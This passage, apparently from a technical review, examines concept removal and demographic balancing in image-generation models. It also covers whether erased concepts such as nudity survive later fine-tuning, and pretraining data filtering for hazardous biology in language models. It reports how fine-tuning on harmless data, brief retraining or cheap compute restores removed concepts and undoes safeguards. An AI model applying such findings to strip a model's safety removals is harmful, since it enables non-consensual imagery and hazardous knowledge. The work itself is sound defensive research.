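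$$\text{removal: } P(a \mid c) \to 0 \qquad\qquad \text{balancing: } P(a_k \mid c) \to \pi_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, such as "a CEO", and $a$ is the concept to remove. The $a_k$ are the alternatives, such as "man" and "woman", and $\pi_k$ is the share chosen for each.

Deletion also doesn't increase the share of a group that the model never draws. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) generated images of CEOs with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and had people label them. The raters judged 94% of the CEOs to be white, 5% Asian, 1% Indian and none Black. If an edit deleted "white" and left the other groups in proportion, 83% of the CEOs would be Asian, 17% Indian and still none Black.

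### Steering away from the majority

Kupssinskü and colleagues' own method, DECoDI, comes close to this experiment. It uses Safe Latent Diffusion's subtraction, but on a description of the over-represented group instead of on nudity. The researchers steered nurses away from "female", firefighters away from "white" and CEOs away from "elderly", and made 200 images of each occupation with steering and 200 without. Two people labelled all 1,200 images for apparent gender, ethnicity and age. They saw the images one at a time in random order and didn't know which had been steered. The table pools their labels.

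| Prompt | Group steered away from | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Women | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Firefighter | White people | 88.5% | 11.25% |
| CEO | Elderly people | 55.75% | 0.5% |

In each case the steering replaced one skew with another. The paper counts the nurse result as fairer, which is true in the narrow sense that 87% men is a little less lopsided than 99.5% women. It concedes that the CEO result was as biased as before in a different direction, since 87.5% of the CEOs were now young. They were also still 96.5% male, because the steering targeted only age.

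The steering also changed untargeted attributes. The share of white CEOs fell from 94% to 53%, and the share of elderly nurses rose from 2% to 33.5%. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that the model's representations of these attributes overlap, so steering one also changes the others. Some of these side effects happen to look like progress, but developers can't rely on that.

The basic problem is that DECoDI pushes every image in the same direction. A weaker push might give half men and half women for one profession, but another profession would need a different strength.

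### Adapting UCE to reach a chosen share

UCE can do better because the developer can choose any output for a phrase. To balance a profession, UCE keeps the phrase instead of replacing it, and mixes in a little of each attribute:

$$v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}\left(c_i + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p\right)$$

In this formula, $c_i$ is the embedding of "CEO", the $a_k$ are the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female", and the weights $\alpha_k$ set how much of each to add or subtract.

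The program has to search for the weights, because the formula can't be used to calculate in advance how far a given shift will change the share of women in the pictures. It generates test images, labels them with CLIP, adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap between the current and desired share, solves for the new matrices, and repeats. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, the program adds it to the list of phrases to preserve, so that later edits to "doctor" don't shift "teacher" again. The correction is stored in the model's weights and adds no computation per image, though later fine-tuning may undo it.

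Gandikota and colleagues tried this on 36 professions with a target of half women and half men. They made 250 images per profession and measured the deviation from the target as

$$\Delta = \frac{|p_{\text{desired}} - p_{\text{actual}}|}{p_{\text{desired}}}$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when every image shows the same gender. The average fell from 0.67 to 0.22. In other words, the more common gender made up about 84% of the images before the edit and 61% after it. For CEOs the deviation fell from 0.87 to 0.28, or from a 94:6 split to 64:36. Because $\Delta$ ignores direction, it doesn't reveal whether the 64% are men or women.

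The edit worked best on professions with a large skew. Five of the 36 professions started with a deviation below 0.2, and three of those ended up further from balance. The deviation for counsellors rose from 0.06 to 0.40, roughly from a 53:47 split to 70:30. A developer should probably put professions that are already balanced on the preserve list from the start. The average deviation of 0.22 is more than twice what the five-point stopping rule allows ($\Delta$ = 0.1). Some professions must therefore have drifted after the program finished editing them, never reached the target, or looked balanced only because the test samples were small.

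A later comparison found less benefit. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and tested six professions, using a score on which lower means more equal shares. With UCE, the gender score rose from 0.85 to 0.90, so the edit didn't help, while the race score fell from 0.63 to 0.50. A developer therefore can't assume that the original result will carry over to another model. The comparison doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because Kim, Kim and Baik were promoting a rival method and used different prompts and a different classifier.

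### Deciding the outcome image by image

Another approach is to choose which images to change. *DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) computed a single vector that turns a prompt for a man into one for a woman. Lee and Kim took three male-dominated job prompts (CEO, firefighter and driver), worked out how each job title's embedding would have to change to produce the same cross-attention output as an explicitly female prompt, and averaged the three changes. Adding this vector to another job title's embedding makes the person look female, and subtracting it makes the person look male. The operator decides what fraction of the images to apply it to.

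If a group has share $s$ and the target is $t$, the fraction of that group's images to convert is

$$f = 1 - \frac{t}{s}$$

In the unedited model's images, 94% of engineers were men, so an even split required converting 47% of those men to women. Lee and Kim's standard setting of one half was close to this, and the deviation from an even split fell from 0.883 to 0.050. Only 81% of doctors were men, so the filter needed to convert 38% of them. It converted 53%, which left about 38% of the doctors as men and a deviation of 0.25 in the other direction. The operator therefore has to measure each profession before correcting it. Stereotypes are a poor guide because Lee and Kim found that the model's skew often ran opposite to the one in standard lists of male and female jobs. For example, the model drew dentists and police officers mostly as women.

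They used CLIP to classify gender in 120 images per profession. On SDXL they used a different measure, the average share of the more common gender. This fell from 83% to 62%, where 50% would be perfect balance. None of the four earlier methods in that comparison got below 81%.

Kim, Kim and Baik's method, Text Embedding Steering (TES), also assigns a gender to each image before making it. The program first generates a quick preview from each random starting point and ranks the previews by how male or female they look to CLIP. It then assigns half of the starting points to each gender. During the first half of the actual generation, it repeatedly estimates what the finished picture $I$ will look like and adjusts the prompt's embedding by an amount $\Delta e$ to reduce

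$$L = -\lambda_a \log \frac{e^{s_{\text{target}}/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{target}}/\tau} + e^{s_{\text{opp}}/\tau}} + \lambda_p\left[1 - \mathrm{sim}(I, T_{\text{base}})\right] + \gamma \lVert \Delta e \rVert^2$$

The scores $s_{\text{target}}$ and $s_{\text{opp}}$ are CLIP's similarity between the picture and descriptions such as "a female person" and "a male person", and $\tau$ sets how sensitive the first term is to the difference between them. The second term keeps the picture close to the original prompt $T_{\text{base}}$, so that a CEO still looks like a CEO. The third limits the change to the embedding. The remaining Greek letters weight the terms.

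On the six professions, TES lowered the gender score from 0.85 to 0.26 and the race score from 0.63 to 0.15. In a separate run, one early adjustment only moved the gender score from 0.82 to 0.81, while the full method lowered it to 0.25, so most of that reduction comes from repeating the adjustment. TES is much slower, though, taking 37 seconds per image instead of 3. EntiGen, an older method that only rewrites the prompt, reached 0.42 for gender in the same comparison, so a hosted service might reasonably start with it.

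With TES, the even split comes from the quota, and the low score shows that the images usually matched it. The model's own tendency hasn't changed, so it returns as soon as someone turns the steering off. The ranking also needs a batch of images. If a user asks for a single image of a CEO, there is nothing to rank, and the service would have to pick the gender at random or keep a running count.

### Judging gender from a picture and counting enough of them

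The people in generated images don't exist, so every label describes only how they look. Most of the studies use only the labels "male" and "female". Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes non-binary people, but they worry that editing a model to show non-binary gender would introduce new stereotypes.

People don't always agree on the labels either. In the DECoDI study, the two raters agreed on the gender of 99% of the original nurses and 92% of the steered ones. For the ethnicity of firefighters, agreement fell from 96% to 74% after steering, perhaps because the steered faces mixed features of several groups. The raters agreed on the age of only half of the original CEOs. So the study's figures for ethnicity and age are much less reliable than those for gender. Gandikota and colleagues thought counting by race was too error-prone, so they only showed example pictures.

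Automatic judges can also be biased. The UCE experiments used CLIP both to tune the weights and to score the result, so an edit could have scored well because of CLIP's mistakes. TES is less exposed to this problem because it steers with CLIP but takes its final labels from a separate face classifier, FairFace. Lee and Kim also found that CLIP matched pictures of men better to a neutral prompt such as "a sheriff", and pictures of women better to "a female sheriff". A developer who checks image quality with CLIP score on neutral prompts may therefore penalise a model for drawing women.

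Small samples add another error. The 95% margin for a share $p$ measured on $n$ images is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 30 images and a share of 50%, the margin is 18 percentage points, so a model that draws women exactly half the time could easily produce anywhere from 10 to 20 of them. When two models are compared on 30 images each, the margin for the difference between them is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 25 points. If one model draws 12 women and the other 18, the 20-point gap is within that margin and doesn't show that the models differ. Reducing the margin for a single model to five points requires about 385 images per profession.

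Averaging over many professions doesn't remove the problem, because $\Delta$ counts chance deviations in both directions as bias. A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.15 on average with 30 images per profession, and 0.05 with 250. Among individual results, UCE moved the split for counsellors 17 points further from even on 250 images, well outside the margin of error of about 9 points for a difference. DebFilter appeared to worsen the imbalance for hairdressers, with the deviation rising from 0.317 to 0.417, but this is a change of only 5 points on 120 images and could easily be chance.

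### When removal itself is uneven

A developer who only wants to remove nudity can still create a demographic skew. Gong and colleagues, who developed RECE, counted male and female body parts separately in the images each edited model made from the I2P prompts. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Female parts | Male parts | Female reduction | Male reduction |
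|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 204 | 56 | – | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 77 | 37 | 62% | 34% |
| UCE | 37 | 27 | 82% | 52% |
| ESD-u | 15 | 13 | 93% | 77% |
| Concept Ablation | 7 | 19 | 97% | 66% |
| RECE | 8 | 10 | 96% | 82% |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 | 4 | 76% | 93% |

Every method except Selective Amnesia removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. Gong and colleagues trace this to their target word, "nudity". In 60 images that the unedited model generated from that prompt, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. An edit that removes what the model associates with "nudity" therefore removes mostly naked women. Naming male nudity as a second target is an obvious thing to try.

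These counts come from NudeNet, which often gets a person's sex wrong, and the male counts are small. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss because it appears across five methods. A combined total hides it, so the developer should report the male and female counts separately. Retraining on filtered data isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem, because filtering can introduce its own biases.

### What erasing gender from a representation guarantees

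Debias-VL removes gender from the text representation before it reaches the image network, by projecting the gender direction out of the prompt's embedding. In the UCE study it lowered the average deviation from 0.67 to 0.55, and in the TES comparison it lowered the gender score from 0.85 to 0.43. These modest results make sense, because even if "CEO" carried no trace of gender, the image network would still have to draw a person, and its training would still favour a man.

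Older research on word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to represent words, also gives reason for caution. An influential 2016 method removed gender bias by taking the direction from "she" to "he" and setting every neutral word's component along it to zero. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remained. They used a standard algorithm to sort the edited vectors of the 1,000 words that had been most strongly gendered into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before.

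The information remained because the edit had hardly changed the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the method mostly hid the bias, much as an edited image model can suppress a concept without deleting it.

Later methods come with a proof. *LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear classifier can predict an attribute $Z$ from a representation $X$ better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average:

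$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every group } z$$

The LEACE method makes the smallest change that prevents linear classifiers from telling groups apart, but its guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that half of one group has the value −1 and half has +1, while everyone in the other group has 0. Both groups average 0, so no linear classifier can tell them apart, but checking whether the value is zero reveals everyone's group. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) includes an example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

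The guarantee also doesn't make later decisions fair. In one test, *LEACE* removed gender from representations of short biographies, which a classifier then used to predict each person's profession. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement.

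In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that some leakage is unavoidable when the attribute and the task are related. In an invented example, 90% of the women in a data set are nurses and 10% are surgeons, while the proportions are reversed for men. A useful score gives nurses 1 and surgeons 0, so women average 0.9 and men 0.1. Linear erasure requires these averages to be equal. To keep nurses one point above surgeons within each gender, every woman must then score 0.8 less than a man in the same job. Female nurses score 0.2 and male nurses 1.0, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can read their gender from the score. Avoiding this leakage means giving up the ability to tell nurses from surgeons. He, Li and colleagues tested LEACE on four image encoders with 85 pairs of facial attributes, and this kind of leakage persisted in all four.

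### Who chooses the target, and what equal numbers leave alone

All the balancing methods need someone to supply the target. UCE takes a list of desired ratios, TES accepts any distribution, and DebFilter's operator sets the fraction to convert. The experiments mostly use equal shares, which are simple to state and test. Labour statistics are an alternative, but someone must choose the country and year, and the images will reproduce any inequality in the statistics. A target could also depend on context, since "a nurse in a Lagos hospital" and "a medieval bishop" both imply something about who should appear. Context-dependent targets are probably closest to what users want, but they are the hardest to specify and audit.

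Setting a demographic target includes choosing the categories. TES divides people into white, Black and Asian, so an equal share is a third. The DECoDI raters also had an "Indian" category, which would make an equal share a quarter. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that the definition of a sensitive attribute varies between cultures and legal systems, so no setting will suit everyone who downloads a model.

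Balancing each attribute separately can also leave combinations badly skewed. If 50 of 100 CEOs are white men and 50 are Black women, the set is half women and half Black people but has no Black men or white women. Gandikota and colleagues found that pictures of "a black person" were 48% male but pictures of "a native american person" were 96% male, so adding Native Americans to improve racial balance would also add men. The developer should therefore set targets for combinations, which requires many more images because each combination is rarer.

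Pictures with a perfect distribution of faces can still portray people in stereotyped ways. Kupssinskü and colleagues, like Lee and Kim, present it as a strength that clothing, pose or background stays the same when the person changes. This helps keep the picture faithful to the prompt, but it also preserves any stereotype in the scene. If the model always shows the doctor speaking and the nurse listening, swapping their genders doesn't change who speaks and who listens.

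The correction can also bring in stereotypes. To steer nurses away from "female", DECoDI used a description written by GPT-4o that included "nurturing demeanor", "gentle expression", "apron" and "lipstick". This treats gentleness as a female trait and steers the images away from it as well as from women, although a gentle male nurse would have been a better correction. A developer can check for this by labelling a sample of the images for gender, expression, activity and setting, then comparing the men and women within each profession.

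## Whether the removal lasts after release

People usually modify a generative model after it is published. An illustrator might train it further on a few hundred drawings, a games studio might adapt it to a house style, and a hobbyist might merge it with another version and upload the result. These changes can affect whether a removed concept stays removed, even if the people making them have no interest in that concept.

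Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. A cheaper technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ alone and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A rank-16 correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has only 32,000 numbers instead of a million, so people can share it as a small separate file. Merging models needs no training. If an edit changed the original weights $W_0$ by $\Delta_E$ and someone else's fine-tuning changed them by $\Delta_F$, averaging the two models gives $W_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_E + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_F$, which keeps only half of the edit. In the toy layer, averaging the edited matrix with the original sends the target phrase to (0.5, 0.5), halfway back to its old output. In a deep network, half an edit may hide more or less than half of the concept.

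The provider of a hosted model decides whether to train it further and can repeat every test before releasing a new version. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, warn that screening the images customers train on isn't enough, because harmless images can also weaken a removal. A developer who releases the weights can't make people who train the model further repeat the tests.

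### What happened to edits for gender balance

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, tested this with two editing methods, UCE and ReFACT. ReFACT changes what the text encoder associates with a phrase, such as which person the model draws for "the Prince of Wales". They then fine-tuned the edited models in four ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, a LoRA variant called DoRA, and DreamBooth, which teaches a model one particular subject from three to five pictures. The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the edits. DreamBooth used ordinary objects and pets, and the other three used 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga *Naruto*.

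The paper concludes that edits "generally fail to persist", but its own gender results are milder than that suggests. The researchers used UCE to balance gender for six professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares the edited model with an unedited one after the same fine-tuning. The last two columns give the average distance from an even split in percentage points, calculated from the paper's figures.

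| Later fine-tuning | Average share, never edited | Average share, edited | Distance, never edited | Distance, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 | 29 | 5 |
| Full | 0.77 | 0.61 | 27 | 13 |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 | 21 | 10 |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 | 29 | 14 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 | 29 | 10 |

These columns show the published numbers as shares of one gender, apparently the stereotypical one for each job. The paper defines its measure as a deviation from 50%, with 0 as perfect. But under that definition, the 0.50 for CEOs after editing would mean a 75:25 split, which seems inconsistent with the paper's presenting the edit as a success.

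After fine-tuning, the edited models were still much closer to balance than the unedited ones, so fine-tuning had not wiped out the edit. Their distance from balance rose from 5 points to between 10 and 14, but with 30 images per profession, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 7 points by chance.

Individual professions shifted more. The figure for teachers fell from 0.53 to 0.24 after LoRA, and the figure for farmers rose from 0.52 to 0.72 after full fine-tuning. The margin of error for a difference between two sets of 30 images is about 25 points, as calculated in the discussion of demographic bias, and only the shift for teachers exceeds it. Chance would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons. The average shift was 11.5 points for three of the fine-tuning methods, and chance would produce about 10. The samples may not all have been the stated size, since no count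 out of 30 gives the 0.49 reported for CEOs after DreamBooth. Even so, there is too little data to show that any particular profession's edit failed.

The DreamBooth row may show only noise. He and colleagues describe their version of DreamBooth as learning a new word while every existing weight stays frozen. If so, prompts without the new word should give the same distribution as before, yet the figure for housekeepers moved from 0.58 to 0.74.

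ReFACT's edits also survived fairly well on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They still worked in 82% to 84% of tests after LoRA fine-tuning, and in 75% to 82% after DoRA. On SDXL, the rates were between 17% and 49%, partly because the edits were weaker there before fine-tuning. The paper recommends UCE as the more durable method, but it tested UCE on gender and unsafe content and ReFACT on objects and people's roles, so differences between the tasks could explain why UCE seemed more durable.

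### What happened to edits for unsafe content

For unsafe content, the researchers drew 50 I2P prompts labelled unsafe and had people judge the pictures. UCE cut the number of unsafe pictures from 10 to 2. The number rose to 8 after full fine-tuning, 11 after fine-tuning with LoRA and 5 with DoRA. Models that had never been edited produced about as many, which suggests that fine-tuning had undone the removal.

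However, Stable Diffusion's safety filter blacked out some of the pictures before anyone could judge them, and the number it blocked varied. The next table therefore adds the blocked pictures to the unsafe ones.

| Later fine-tuning | Never edited: unsafe + blocked | Edited: unsafe + blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 8 = 18 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| Full | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| LoRA | 14 + 4 = 18 | 11 + 4 = 15 |
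| DoRA | 6 + 10 = 16 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The edit halved the combined count, and the improvement survived full fine-tuning and DoRA but mostly disappeared after LoRA. The filter makes mistakes, so this count isn't a true rate of unsafe pictures either, but it weakens the paper's claim that DoRA reverses edits most strongly. The rise from 9 to 15 after LoRA could still be chance with only 50 pictures.

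FLUX gives a cleaner comparison because the filter blocked nothing. UCE reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning raised it to 7. A fine-tuned model without the edit produced 9. About half of the benefit disappeared here, though the samples are just as small.

### Why harmless pictures can bring a concept back

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, had already found that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on seemingly unrelated images could restore removed concepts. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $L_c$ be the model's error when it draws the removed concept, and let $g$ be the gradient that the new training data produce. A training step of size $\alpha$ changes the error to approximately

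$$L_c(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_c(\theta) - \alpha\, g \cdot \nabla L_c(\theta)$$

If the dot product is positive, the training step that improves the model on the new pictures also makes it better at drawing the removed concept, even though none of those pictures shows the concept.

In the toy layer, the edit sent the target (1, 0) to (0, 1) and, as a side effect, moved a related phrase, (0.8, 0.6), to (0.45, 0.95). Suppose a user repairs this side effect by training the layer to give the related phrase its old output back, without including the target in the training. The smallest change that does this also moves the target's output to (0.28, 0.72), which is 28% of the way back to where it started.

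Kim and colleagues found evidence of something similar in a real model. They stored a nudity removal in one LoRA module and trained a second module on five pictures of sneakers while the first was attached. When they attached only the second module to the unedited model, 62% of the pictures it generated were harmful, compared with 32% for a module trained on the same sneakers without the removal. The module trained with the removal attached had apparently learned to counteract it as well as to draw sneakers.

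They also measured how much nudity came back after fine-tuning on three sets of cartoon pictures without overt nudity. The table gives the percentage of images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 that show exposed body parts. SDD is another removal method that works by fine-tuning.

| Removal | Before | After *Pokémon* | After *Naruto* | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
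| ESD, full weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, as LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, full weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, as LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

These losses are much larger than measurement error. Fine-tuning on Danbooru did the most damage, and its pictures were the closest to the removed concept, since the researchers chose the set to lie on the border between safe and unsafe. The full-weights version of ESD had cut exposure by 80% before fine-tuning. Afterward, averaged over the three sets, it still cut exposure roughly in half compared with a fine-tuned model that had never been edited.

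Even training on as few as five *Pokémon* pictures brought nudity back early, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. A user who stops training as soon as the pictures look right may therefore already have undone part of the removal.

### Which removals last longest

Whether a removal survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the method. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 after each of eleven removal methods and measured how much more harmful its output became. The table gives their robustness scores for six of the methods; higher is better. The first two columns are for fine-tuning on ordinary captioned photographs, and the third averages four full fine-tuning runs with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi.

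| Removal | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.756 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.923 | 0.340 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn do badly under full fine-tuning, although both train the model against hostile inputs. That training prepares the model for unusual inputs but not for changes to its weights. RECE is weaker than STEREO in most recovery tests but lasts better under full fine-tuning, so a developer has to test each kind of resistance separately.

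The scores themselves are hard to interpret. The paper defines robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta_h}}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the rise in harmful output. By this formula, 0.5 means no change, and a higher score means that fine-tuning made the model safer. The published scores can't all follow it, though. SalUn produced harmful output only 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning, so even a fall to zero would give a score of 0.55, yet its score after LoRA is 1.000. The scores would make sense if someone had doubled the formula, so that 1 meant no change. With either version, and with harm measured in percent, AdvUnlearn's 0.159 corresponds to a rise of only about two percentage points. The ranking is therefore more useful than the scores.

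LoRA seems to undo less of the removal than full fine-tuning does for six of the eleven methods, but the LoRA runs made one to three passes through the data, compared with 10 to 20 for full fine-tuning, so the shorter training may explain the difference. Alam and colleagues also tested UCE and ESD on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. UCE's removal again lasted better than ESD's, so its advantage isn't limited to one old model.

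### Retraining on purpose

People who want a removed concept back can train the model for it directly. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, removed ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then briefly retrained the model in two ways, one taking about 200 steps and the other 500. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object.

| Removal | Unedited | After removal | After 200 steps | After 500 steps |
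|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timing test with one of the objects, both kinds of retraining took less than seven minutes on a single high-end consumer graphics card. UCE's removal held up well during harmless training, but this retraining quickly reversed it.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the removals had only suppressed the objects. But as in some other recovery tests, the retraining itself may have taught the models the objects again. The longer retraining used example pictures of the target, and the shorter one, according to the paper's formula, took its training signal from the unedited model. Neither had a control in which a model learned an object that was new to it. Even so, seven minutes of training is a low barrier for anyone who downloads the weights.

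### Defences against relearning

Kim and colleagues propose a defence called Modular LoRA. It keeps the removal in a separate module, detaches the module while the user's fine-tuning runs, and reattaches it afterwards:

$$W^{\star} = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$$

Here $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ is the removal and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$ is what the model learned from the user's data without it. Because the removal is absent during training, the new module doesn't learn to counteract it. Average exposure after training on the three cartoon sets was 6.1% for ESD and 1.8% for SDD, compared with 17.1% and 29.1% when the removal stayed attached during training.

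A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can use this approach because it controls when the module is removed and reattached. The approach doesn't suit a public release, since users would receive the unedited weights and could leave the module off.

Other defences try to make the published weights resistant to fine-tuning. Meta-Unlearning simulates later fine-tuning while it removes the concept, and is designed so that related harmless concepts deteriorate if someone trains the removed concept back in. *GIFT* (2025) also aims to make models resistant to malicious fine-tuning while keeping safe concepts.

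*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) adds a step after the removal to make it harder to undo. For "golf ball", they record the network's internal signals for similar-looking things, such as pearls and eggs. They then run 100 more training steps, subtracting from each update the part that lies along the main directions of those signals. This takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning.

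They tested eight combinations of removal method and concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten stages of fine-tuning on data progressively less related to the target. They counted a concept as revived if a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and the pictures matched it nearly as well as the original model's did. Without hardening, the concept never revived in four of the combinations: both that used Receler, and Van Gogh's style after ESD-x and after UCE. In a fifth, UCE had failed to remove golf balls in the first place.

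Only three combinations therefore needed the defence, and it fully protected one of them. It stopped Van Gogh's style from returning after ESD-u, although the classifier's peak of 28.6% was only just under the threshold. Golf balls still returned after ESD-u, but at stage 4 instead of stage 1. After ESD-x, they returned at stage 4 with or without the defence.

The paper's own results are too weak to support its claim that hardening guarantees that later fine-tuning can't undo a removal. In the published algorithm, the restriction applies only to the developer's 100 steps, so someone who downloads the model can train it without that restriction.

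Independent tests of these defences are scarce. Kim and colleagues tested their own method, as did Aladawi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *SPQR*. The public leaderboard of Mansi and colleagues covers hostile inputs but has no category for whether removal survives fine-tuning. Researchers who hadn't designed UCE, RECE or STEREO compared those methods, so that evidence is more independent. For now, a developer has better evidence for choosing a durable removal method than for adding a defence to a weak one.

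The developer can also test before release whether the removal lasts. To do this, they fine-tune the edited model and an unedited copy on the same harmless data, including pictures of people and captions in other languages, then repeat the earlier tests on both. They need the unedited copy to tell whether the removal has been undone or the new data would have caused the same change anyway. Models trained on filtered data need the same test.

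### What people can already use

AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026) shows the conditions that a published model enters. It examined image-editing tools on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, which also runs many of them for visitors in web apps called Spaces. The nonprofit identified the nine models behind the platform's highest-ranked Spaces, gave each an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven complied. By contrast, Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that the hosted services Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests.

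The audit shows that someone who wants a fake nude may not need to reverse a removal, because unprotected tools are easy to reach online. It doesn't test concept removal itself, since it gives no sign that anyone had removed nudity from the seven models. These tools also alter an existing picture, whereas most removal research concerns pictures made from text. One request per model is too few to give a reliable rate.

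AI Forensics also ran its own Spaces to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of cases and minors in 6.7%. AI Forensics found signs of output checks in only 3% of the Spaces it audited.

Hugging Face could add such checks, because Spaces run on its servers even when the weights are public. In an August follow-up, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) built a system that automatically submits test pictures to Spaces and checks whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. It found several more Spaces that could undress people. Hugging Face could use a similar system to decide which Spaces to block, but this would not affect copies of the models that people run on their own computers.

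## Removal compared with changing the data or the training

All the edits described so far change a model that has already learned the concept. Developers can instead try to prevent the model from learning it, by removing the concept from the training data or by training against it along the way. The reasoning is that if the model never learned the concept, no prompt or change to its internal signals could bring it back, and anyone who wanted it would have to train the model on it from scratch.

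Filtering the training data can fail because filters miss examples and because a model can sometimes produce something it never saw by combining things it did see. For hazardous knowledge in language models, changing the data or the training is still more robust than editing the trained model. The case for intervening early is much weaker for visual concepts such as nudity.

### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of text

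O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that might help someone build a weapon. To find these documents, they had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and searched all the training data for those terms. Nearly 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks and were kept. A small classifier read the rest and discarded those it judged hazardous, which took 0.83% of the computation used in training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had caught, 8.4% of the total.

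The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards.

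The main safeguard in that comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it reads hazardous text. It did about as well as filtering until someone trained the model further. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid much of its effect, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

The experiment probably overstates how well the filter works, because the filter's list of terms came from the same collection of documents that the researchers later used for the fine-tuning attack. A real filter also has to cover topics that its designers didn't think of.

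How much protection 10,000 steps gives depends on whether an attacker is short of computing power or training material. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap but argue that good training material is the real obstacle. They point out that even the fairly harmless public datasets and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

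Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, on data without viral proteins. These models were worse at predicting viral proteins than models trained on the full data, but about as good at predicting other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model. So filtering gives little lasting protection when the missing data are easy to get.

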